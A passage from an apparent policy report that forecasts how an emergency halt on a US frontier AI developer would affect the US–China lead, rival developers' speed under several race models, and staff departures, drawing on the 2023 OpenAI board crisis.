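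$$L_{\text{after}} = L\left(1 - \frac{s}{T}\right)$$

The lead divided by the catch-up time, $L/T$, is the follower's pace as a fraction of the leader's when the follower can't learn from the leader's new work. If the American lead is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12, China alone would progress at half the American pace. With the same catch-up time, the full range of leads, 4 to 8 months, gives a third to two thirds of the American pace.

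The table shows the US lead after a nationwide halt, in months of progress at the American pace before the stop. The first row leaves out borrowing and assumes China maintains that full pace throughout. The last row assumes the stop provokes China into raising its pace by half.

| Assumption about China | After 3 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full American pace | US ahead by 1 to 5 | China ahead by 10 to 14 |
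| Keeps going alone, catching up in 12 months | US ahead by 3 to 6 | China ahead by 2 to 4 |
| Speeds up by half | US ahead by 2.5 to 5 | China ahead by 5 to 10 |

On the AI Futures Project's figures, a 3-month stop would reduce the American lead by a quarter, while an 18-month stop would eliminate it by month 12 and leave China ahead. These estimates make the simplifying assumption that China catches up at a steady pace. If American models stay on sale, Chinese developers would probably gain fastest in the early months by copying them, so the result of a 3-month halt to training could fall between the first two rows. This early gain matters less over 18 months, because copying alone cannot take developers past the model they are copying.

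The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much orders under the FRONTIER Act would shorten the lead. A 45-day provisional order that applied to every US developer would shorten it by an eighth, or two to four weeks. Adding a 90-day final order would bring the total loss to about 1.5 to 3 months.

An 18-month stop could also end early. The AI Futures Project points out that the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. At month nine the US lead would be down to one or two months, so the US should decide whether to restart before then.

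Theft could change this estimate. American companies cannot yet keep out a determined state, so if they race to build a much stronger model, China might steal it almost as soon as it exists. Harjas (2026) makes this case in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, based on a July break-in at OpenAI in which a security startup took control of two employee accounts. If a stop gives engineers time to fix such weaknesses, the US might have a larger usable lead afterwards than it would have had by racing. But that benefit depends on the security work getting done, which an emergency order does not by itself require.

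### Whether a compute advantage makes slowing affordable

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is compute and that the lead of a few months matters much less. Parrack puts the US advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. Other estimates are similar: Wang estimates seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the US 77% of compute capacity and China 12%, or a little over six to one.

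As AI does more of the research, research labour increasingly depends on compute. A leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Because extra researchers and experiments get in each other's way, Parrack estimates that the US company's research is only about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable models. The US could therefore use some of its lead for safety work and still match China's pace with a fraction of its compute.

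Compute also runs AI workers. Suppose China has one unit of compute and puts half into research. The US has nine, so if it matches that half unit, it has 8.5 left for everything else, 17 times what China has left. Parrack adds that steady progress might be no slower, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

Parrack's research estimate is close to the AI Futures Project's figures. If American research runs 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, Chinese research runs at about 53% of the American pace. The AI Futures Project's 6-month lead and 12-month catch-up imply 50%. Both estimates are rough, so their agreement is only weak evidence for the middle row of the table.

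Parrack's argument is about pacing, though, and a halt is a different matter. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15% on the share of compute that goes to making models more capable, and their example company now spends 64%. Parrack's figures imply that research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute, so the cap would leave that company at about half speed. It would still roughly match a China working alone. A company under an order to stop training gets no research benefit from its chips until the order ends. The advantage then returns, and at those speeds the US would need about four to nine months to make up the deficit from an 18-month stop. (Chips that pile up in the meantime could shorten that.)

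Parrack raises three objections, the first being that China might pool its compute when the US cannot. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that a country's total compute matters less than how much it can concentrate in one developer. It judged that China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000. By Parrack's own ratio, if the leading Chinese developer holds less than about 29% of its country's compute, pooling all of China's compute would give that developer more than the leading American company has. But pooling takes time to organise and would leave little compute for China's other uses of AI, so a 3-month stop probably would not prompt it, though an 18-month stop might.

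The second objection is that export controls might fail while the US is going slowly. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips alone will largely fail to hold China back, partly because of smuggling. Anthropic has described a 2028 in which the loopholes stay open and Chinese companies catch up, although it has a commercial interest in closing those loopholes. Wang is less worried. He thinks Chinese chips are at least a decade from competing with the best American ones, and notes that Beijing restricts purchases from Nvidia. Again, the length of the stop matters most, since a few months of smuggling will not overturn a ratio of seven or nine to one.

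The remaining objection to a long stop, that the US could lose its lead by accident, seems the strongest. The US can restart in time only if someone notices that its lead is running out, and outsiders cannot see China's unreleased models. The hacking scores of July and October show how fast a comfortable gap can close.

Senior US officials reject even a temporary moratorium. Qi, citing Reuters, reports that in mid-September House Speaker Mike Johnson said there could not be one without losing the competitive edge to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Johnson's forecast is about right for a unilateral stop of 18 months but wrong for one of three months, unless the lead is much shorter than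 anyone quoted here believes. Trump's remark would justify fearing a short stop only if the race were going to end within a few months, which someone who expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself this winter could reasonably believe.

### How China has responded to the calls for a slowdown

The forecast should include the probability of a matching halt in China, which would preserve the lead. China's public response so far suggests that this probability is low. Two days after Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). But Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China, as Castillo and Chan note, so Guo was responding to proposals both to slow down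 and to hold China back. China's minister of state security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, which suggests that Chinese officials do not dismiss the dangers.

Commentators in the Global Times were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Qi that no company would slow down, though each wanted the others to. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, criticised the American assumption that one side must lose and wanted the major economies to coordinate.

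By the end of November, the companies said they had slowed down. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, largely to fix security, and Altman said OpenAI had slowed "at a real competitive cost". The response in China was no more receptive than before. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, relaying a South China Morning Post report). Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the speed, with strict safety rules like those in civil aviation. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, was more cautious and warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed its limits.

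Gao would, however, restrict systems that can exceed their design parameters or change their own objectives, which is close to one of the triggers in the Kill Switch Act. Chinese experts who reject a general slowdown might therefore accept a halt to a particular kind of model after an incident, especially if the US shared the evidence. They are less likely to accept a lasting arrangement. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

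A probability of about one in ten that China would match a unilateral American halt within three months seems a sensible starting estimate. It should be higher if the danger is specific and Chinese developers can reproduce it. None of these officials or experts threatened to speed up in response to a stop, and Chinese developers who are already short of chips have limited ability to do so.

### When someone else in the same country takes the work

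Rivals can also gain by taking over a particular job. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, and Google was one of its contractors. Thousands of Google employees objected, and in June 2018 the company told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over a central role, and Anduril, Microsoft and Amazon also won work on it. In 2024 Palantir received a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project. Soon after deciding to leave, Google published a pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it dropped in 2025.

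Google's exit from Maven had much more effect on who did the work than on whether it was done. Maven's later growth was not a consequence of the exit, since the Pentagon would probably have expanded a useful programme if Google had stayed. The plausible second-order effects are a stronger Palantir and perhaps some delay. Google also gave nine months' notice, which the customer would not get in an emergency stop.

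Substitution was easy because the customer still wanted the work, had money, and could find several companies able to do it. The last condition doesn't hold, at least for a while, when a frontier model has no close equal. The first may not hold either if the government itself orders the stop because it fears the work, although one department can easily want work that another has halted.

### Whose access a delay delays

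OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In early December 2026, the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced restrictions on access to the findings but no pause.

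In a 2026 reply, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The two separate discoveries support this view, since a third developer with a similar model could presumably make one too, but they don't show how soon a foreign rival could do so. If Chinese developers are six months behind in this field, a pause might still be useful, provided defenders use it to replace the weak algorithms.

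*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much rivals gain. In its welfare model, a developer decides whether to release the weights of a finished AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. Groups without access can get a substitute by stealing the model, distilling it or waiting for a rival's version. Each group $i$ gets one at a constant rate $\lambda_i$ per year, so its average wait is $1/\lambda_i$ years. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers wait just over a year on average and ordinary defenders about 17 months, so withholding the model delays defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at.

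If the model would give a group $q_i$ units of extra ability, release adds $q_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$ to the group's expected ability after $t$ years, since some members would have found a substitute anyway. With Commey's baseline numbers, release adds 0.43 units for sophisticated attackers and 0.47 for defenders after one year. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full $q_i$ because they have almost no other way to get such a model, and their gain is the main argument for withholding it.

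A middle course gives selected defenders the model first. It works only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before public release. If defenders finish at rate $\mu$ and the head start lasts $\tau$ years, the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

where $\lambda_S$ is the rate for sophisticated attackers. In the baseline, defenders need about five months on average. A 3-month head start then succeeds 42% of the time and an 18-month one 72%, and no head start, however long, does noticeably better. Replacing cryptography across the internet is much slower work. If it takes two years on average, the chances fall to 10% and 31%.

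These inputs are illustrative, and the best policy changes with them. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, the head start for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and nearly unrestricted release in 7%. Permanent control was best in only 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38% of those with the most.

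Commey's model starts from a finished AI model, so it applies to a halt in deployment and not to a halt in training. The June directive cut off even the trusted defenders who had Mythos. An order that exempted them would have kept Mythos from opportunists while letting the defenders continue using it to find and fix vulnerabilities.

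## Use race models to check how rivals will respond

The arithmetic of leads takes a rival's pace as given. A race model is a mathematical model of competitors who choose between speed and safety, and it predicts their pace from what each stands to gain or lose. The same stop can make a rival speed up or slow down. If a health inspector closes one of two late-night takeaways, the other might stay open longer to catch the extra customers, or shut early because it has no competition left. You can't tell which from the number of takeaways, but you might from the owner's costs and takings.

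A developer whose competitor has to stop can speed up, hold steady or slow down. Its best reply is whichever leaves it best off. Published models give different best replies, mostly for reasons a forecaster can check.

### How a runner-up sets the leader's safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. The model has five ingredients:

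- Capability, $c$, is how good a team is at building AI. It lies between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$.
- Safety effort, $s$, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, $e$, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The number of teams is $n$.
- Information is what the teams know about capabilities: nothing, only their own, or everyone's.

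A team's score is $c - s$, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$. If it works, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - e$ to everyone else. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. When $\mu$ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes $\mu$ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

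Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$.

1. The leader chooses safety $s_1$. If the follower stays behind, the leader wins and the follower can expect $s_1(1 - e)$.
2. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below $s_1 - \Delta$. It then wins and can expect about $s_1 - \Delta$.
3. Overtaking pays if $s_1 - \Delta > s_1(1 - e)$, which simplifies to $s_1 > \Delta / e$.
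4. The leader can therefore afford safety of $\Delta / e$, or 1 if that is smaller, and no more. The chance of disaster is $1 - \Delta / e$.

The follower loses, but its willingness to cut corners determines how careful the winner can be. The formula is the same with more teams, because only the runner-up is close enough to affect the winner's caution.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula is easy to apply to a stop, although they did not study one. For example, three teams, A, B and C, might have capabilities of 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8, and enmity of 0.8.

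| Event | Who leads, and by how much | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | A, by 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A stops for good | B, by 0.3 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| A stops briefly, loses 0.3 and returns | A, by 0.1 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| B stops for good | A, by 0.7 | 0.875 | 12.5% |
| C stops for good | A, by 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |

The brief stop is the most dangerous because it produces a near tie. This row is the relevant one for an emergency order, which roughly amounts to halting the leader for a few months. The effect of completely removing the leader depends on the gap between second and third place. If C's capability were 0.4 instead of 0.8, B would lead by 0.7, and removing A would cut the chance of disaster to 12.5%.

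In this model, knowing more about teams' capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% if everybody knows everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks, whereas a team that knows nothing has to base its decision on the average case.

### When a paused rival is worth copying

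*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the usual argument against stopping alone, which is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. One of its reasons is that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out when it fails. In their model, a leading state and a following state each decide once whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all valuable work. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but anyone can check the model's algebra.

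A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of the AI, both states lose $C$. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues let $C$ exceed the value of winning. A state that pauses has a safety level of $s = 1$, and a state that races has $s = 0.85$, so it has a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Technological uncertainty, $\sigma$, determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

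Let $p$ be a state's chance of losing when both behave alike, and let $B = (1-s)/\sigma$ be the boost from racing. If the other state pauses, pausing is the best reply when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)p - 1$$

and if the other state races, pausing is the best reply when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{B}-1\right)p - 1$$

Suppose the winner takes everything ($W = 1$), $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the leader would win an even contest 73% of the time. The table gives the lowest $C$ at which each state would pause, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

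| | If the other state pauses | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Follower | 2.8 | 13.4 |

If both states put the cost of catastrophe at 1, the leader would pause if the follower did, but the follower would race regardless. Stopping the follower would therefore slow the leader, but not vice versa. At a cost of 3, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust, each state copies the other. If both were racing, they would continue, but an order that stopped either one would give the other a reason to pause. At a cost of 5, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then pauses too.

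The formulas also imply that, as long as $C$ is not negative, a pause by one state never leads its rival to race when that rival would otherwise have held back, whatever the values of the other inputs.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a "pause" here means slow, careful development, so a paused leader in the example still beats a racing follower 38% of the time. A state that halts development completely can't win while the halt lasts. Its rival has little reason to hurry, unless the rival expects the halt to end and wants a lead too large to close by then.

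### When restraint depends on a threat

Companies can change speed as they go, which a model with a single choice leaves out. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, $g$. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a catastrophe that would end all their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate $\beta$.

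Fudenberg and Koh, who are economists, condense the danger of racing ahead of safety into one number, the effective hazard $\lambda$. Its size determines which patterns of behaviour are stable, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its own strategy:

- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms race.
- Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
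- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is stable and racing forever is not.

In one of their examples, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader's capability and the level of safety are both 0.20, and the follower's capability is 0.10. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down to match the pace of safety while the follower races to catch up, and then both keep pace with safety. But if the follower would keep racing after catching up, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races for a gain of 1.5%.

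A follower would work at full speed during a leader's halt whether or not it was hostile, so its early speed is poor evidence of hostility. It is more useful to forecast what the follower will do once it has caught up.

Their model covers firms that slow down by choice. A forced halt can have the opposite effect, because in the middle range each firm holds back partly to keep the other from racing. A firm under an order can't race, so the threat disappears. Suppose the two firms start level with each other and with safety, and the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. Putting these numbers into Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula gives:

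| What the other firm does | Value of pacing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Paces if this firm paces, races if it races | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Stays frozen under a permanent order | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The order makes the free firm better off whether it races or holds back, but it also makes racing the better choice. The second result depends on how the hazard grows. If the hazard starts near zero and climbs steeply, as in their example, the free firm still holds back.

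This matters more at the end of 2026 than it would have a year earlier. When every developer is already going as fast as it can, stopping one can do little to speed up the others. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they have slowed down, and an order against one could remove part of the other's reason to go slowly.

### How several developers respond to one prize

Two-player models can't show what happens among the companies left in the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled $N$ identical developers that each choose a fixed share of compute for research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. Otherwise, every developer keeps a basic value, $B$ (unrelated to the boost in Roussel and colleagues' model), and one also wins a prize, $\Pi$. Finishing sooner improves a developer's odds of winning.

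The central quantity is a hurdle: how much hazard one more month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. For a racing developer it is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is the advantage of arriving a month earlier and $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi + NB)$ is the prize's share of everything at stake. The $N$ in front of $r$ is there because each developer bears only one $N$th of the hazard it adds. With three developers, $r = 0.25\%$, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A common rule for all three would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25%.

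Gan's illustrative race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers each put 50% of their compute into research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three follow a common rule, the research share falls to 0.06%, the race lasts 69 months and the risk drops to 6%. If only one developer adopts the 0.06% share, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. The risk reduction is then 27% of what the common rule achieves.

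The rivals slow down a little in this example, but they can also speed up. With one fewer competitor, each remaining developer is more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution. But the contest between those who remain may be tighter, which favours speed. Gan shows that when one developer slows slightly, the others slow too if $\Pi/B > N(N-2)$, and speed up if $\Pi/B$ is below that threshold. The table restates the threshold as the prize's share of everything at stake. The last column gives the corresponding threshold for a complete stop, calculated from Gan's payoffs on the assumption that the remaining developers are equal.

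| Developers before the stop | Rivals slow after a slight slowdown if the prize share exceeds | Rivals slow after a complete stop if it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 67% | 56% |
| 5 | 75% | 69% |

If one of two developers stops, the other always slows down, because it has nobody left to beat. When there are many developers, the remaining ones slow down only if winning is worth far more than staying in business. If customers spread their spending over several AI companies, winning is worth less, so a stop is more likely to speed up the others.

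### Stopping the leader, a follower or everyone

| Model | Stop the leader | Stop a follower | Stop everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | More or less danger, depending on the next gap; a brief stop that creates a near tie is worst | Less danger if it was the runner-up, otherwise no change | No race during the stop |
| Roussel and colleagues | The follower holds steady or slows | The leader holds steady or slows, and needs less fear of catastrophe to do so | Safe by assumption |
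| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | The follower races until it is level, then may pace or race on | The leader may slow, hold steady or abandon its restraint | Danger falls as safety catches up |
| Gan | Rivals slow or speed up, depending on the prize and the number of developers | The same, because developers are identical | Most of the danger goes, if a common rule slows everybody |

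Race models differ most clearly on the effect of stopping a close runner-up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is the best single stop because the leader can be careful without fear of being overtaken. Under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, it can do harm because the leader was holding back for fear that the runner-up would retaliate and overtake it. A forecaster can judge which model fits better from the leader's past behavior. If the leader has been cutting its tests short to stay ahead, Armstrong and colleagues' mechanism is at work. If it has publicly slowed down on condition that others do too, the threat of retaliation probably matters.

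Fudenberg and Koh reached a more hopeful result in an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (2026). It assumes that a firm which stops can never restart, and that progress is more valuable to a firm when its rival is more advanced. A firm therefore has less reason to advance if its rival has stopped. In one of their examples, two evenly matched firms both stop at a technology level of about 3.5. If an order froze one of them at 2, the other would keep going but, by the same formulas, stop at about 2.8. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* leaves out this effect because, in its model, a rival's level doesn't change the percentage gain from a firm's own progress. Whether the effect exists in practice is an empirical question about customers. If they mostly buy the best model and ignore the rest, a close rival makes each improvement worth more, so freezing that rival makes progress less urgent for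 the other firm.

The two papers also treat danger during a halt differently. *Racing to Ruin* treats only development as hazardous, so stopping it ends the risk at once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a capability that is ahead of safety stays dangerous until safety catches up, which is closer to the situation under an order that halts training but leaves a dangerous model in use.

Who counts as "everyone" also depends on the model. Gan's model contains only domestic developers, so an order covering every American company would stop everyone in it, but the same order would stop only the leader in the two-state model.

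Removing a company also frees its staff and chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed, so having fewer firms can reduce the danger. But if each remaining firm ends up with more resources, powerful AI arrives sooner, and risk can rise or fall depending on the size of the market. A stop that leaves the company's chips idle can therefore have different effects from one that sends them to its competitors.

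### How well the assumptions hold

All these models assume that players calculate their own interest correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race in which they repeatedly chose between Safe, which moved them one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

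Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor people's general attitude to risk had a detectable effect on how often they chose Unsafe. But in the analysis of 338 participants, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just done so. This is consistent with rivals copying what they see, and suggests that a visible halt might make the others more cautious.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effect only after their planned tests had failed. Among players who had just seen mutual safe play, the effect is statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another, and the estimate changes direction for players who had just chosen Unsafe. Only the player who took a risk bore it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt competitors too. Chief executives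 who answer to investors may also behave differently from the participants. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that a rival will respond smoothly to a change in danger, but its coefficients don't apply to AI companies.

Most of the models also assume that competitors can see each other's position. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh relax this assumption, so that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms can get stuck racing forever, because neither can expect the other to respond in time if it stops. Doubt about whether the rival is rational can have the same effect. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if everyone else paused, and Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Their remarks fit a problem of trust much better than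 a prisoner's dilemma.

An official order removes some of that doubt, but only if rivals hear of it. An unpublished provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would give them no reason to slow down. Competitors who can respond to one another need to see what the others are doing, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* likewise finds pacing harder to sustain when firms hide their internal models. The two-team example above seems to favor secrecy because its players take more risks when they know more, but they move only once and can never respond to what they learn. For an emergency stop, it is probably safer to announce the halt but withhold details that show exactly how close the runner-up is.

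Assuming a single finish line simplifies a race model, but few real technologies have one. Roussel and colleagues admit that the losing state might go on to build its own superintelligence, creating another chance of catastrophe. If so, stopping one careless developer only postpones the danger it poses. Rivals may also have different goals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a Chinese company might respond to an American halt by selling more of its existing products without changing its research.

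None of the four main models distinguishes a stop that a company chooses from one that a government imposes. A company that gives up revenue voluntarily shows rivals that it has seen something worrying. An order may show only that officials are worried or that they dislike the company, as some could have suspected in June. But an order is harder to abandon. Gan points out that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, since each developer would gain by breaking it. An order that expires in 45 days does not solve this problem either, because rivals know the company will return.

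### Finding the quantity that matters

The numbers in these models are mostly assumptions. Gan, for example, chose the advantage of arriving early so that racing developers would spend 50% of their compute on research, and took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Neither figure is evidence of how fast real companies race. The models are more useful for finding which facts would change a forecast.

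The method is to move one input from its lowest believable value to its highest and see whether the rival's reply changes direction. Lowering Gan's risk at full speed from 75% to 25% shrinks the gap between racing and a common rule from 69 percentage points to 21, but racing remains faster, so a forecaster who only needs the direction can leave that argument alone. Changing the number of developers or the size of the prize can turn a rival that slows into one that speeds up. Applied to the other models too, this gives a short list of things to investigate before a stop:

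- **The rival's own estimate of the danger.** In the two-state example, raising the cost of catastrophe from 1 to 3 changes the follower's reply to a stopped leader from racing to pausing. Look for whether its engineers can reproduce the fault, and whether it has ever delayed a product over a similar one.
- **The value of winning compared with surviving.** Look at how much business goes to the top-ranked model and how quickly customers move when the ranking changes.
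- **Restraint that the stop could undo.** Read the conditions that rivals attached to their promises to slow down.
- **The gaps that remain.** Compare the runner-up with the stopped company at the end of the halt, and with whoever is in third place.

The first item is the only one an order can improve by itself. Rivals may accept that their own models have the same fault if officials share the evidence behind the stop with them. This could affect their response more than any change in the length of the halt.

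If one American developer is halted for 45 days, a sensible starting forecast is about an 80% chance that its rivals' research continues at much the same speed. Even in Gan's example, where one developer holds back permanently, the others finish only about two months later than they otherwise would. The remaining 20% should go mostly to rivals slowing down if they can reproduce the fault, and mostly to their speeding up if they had been holding back only because the stopped company was doing the same.

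## Estimate who will leave and where they will go

A rival can gain from a stop by hiring the people idled by it. Even if an order freezes a company's chips and models, its researchers are still free to leave. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher there can resign from one developer on Friday and start at another on Monday.

Forecasting departures starts with dividing the staff into groups that would respond differently. The forecast for each group depends on what keeps people in their jobs, how much of that the stop takes away, and who could hire them and how quickly. The table lists these factors by group for a halt to training that leaves existing products running.

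| Group | What keeps them | What the halt takes away | Who could hire them soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability researchers, who make models stronger | Compute, good colleagues, equity | Their experiments, and so most of their work | Rival developers |
| Safety researchers | Purpose, access to the strongest models | Little, unless the order also covers internal use | Rivals, non-profit testers, government institutes |
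| Engineers who run the products | Pay and equity | Little, unless deployment stops too | Almost any technology company |
| Foreign nationals in any of these jobs | A visa tied to the employer, as well as the above | Access to the models, if the order singles them out as the June directive did | A US rival that takes over the visa, or an employer abroad |

Visas can affect when foreign workers leave. A worker on an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor after a job ends. If a company keeps its staff on the payroll during a halt, that period doesn't start unless it later lays them off.

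Where people go matters as much as how many leave. A researcher who joins a rival brings knowledge of what worked and what failed, and the research continues there. If the rival is abroad, the research may be beyond the reach of any American order. If the researcher leaves the field, research slows a little everywhere. When employees threaten to leave together, the threat can be enough to reverse the decision, so they may never have to go.

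### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

The clearest case of a collective threat began on Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Fortune (2023) reported that by Monday Altman was due to run a new "advanced AI research team" at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. By then, most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to follow him. Fortune (2023) reported an early count of more than 500 of 700 employees who had signed a letter to demand that the board resign. The total later passed 700 out of about 770, and Altman was back within five days of his dismissal.

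The directors were reluctant to explain why they had dismissed Sam Altman. At one meeting, senior managers threatened to quit unless the directors gave their reasons or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, from DeepLearning.AI. All but one of the directors who voted for the dismissal have since left.

This was not a safety stop. The board did not halt any research or product, and the interim chief executive it chose, Emmett Shear, wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising the models. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary, which was favourable to Altman. Early reports had described a quarrel between Altman and the chief scientist, Ilya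 Sutskever, over the speed of commercialisation, but Sutskever's sworn testimony of 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, dealt largely with Altman's conduct. According to TechStory, OpenAI replied that its review had already examined those claims.

Forecasters can learn most from how badly the insiders predicted the response. WilmerHale found that the board had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever, who had worked there since its founding, testified that he had not expected the employees to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. He and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had helped document Altman's behaviour, yet both signed the letter to bring him back. Asking employees whether they agree with a stop is therefore a poor way to find out whether they would fight it. A better question is what they would do if they thought the stop would destroy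 the company.

The threat was credible because Microsoft said it had a job for everyone, already supplied OpenAI's compute and had rights to much of its technology. The employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A board that suddenly halted its company's main project without saying why could face a similar revolt.

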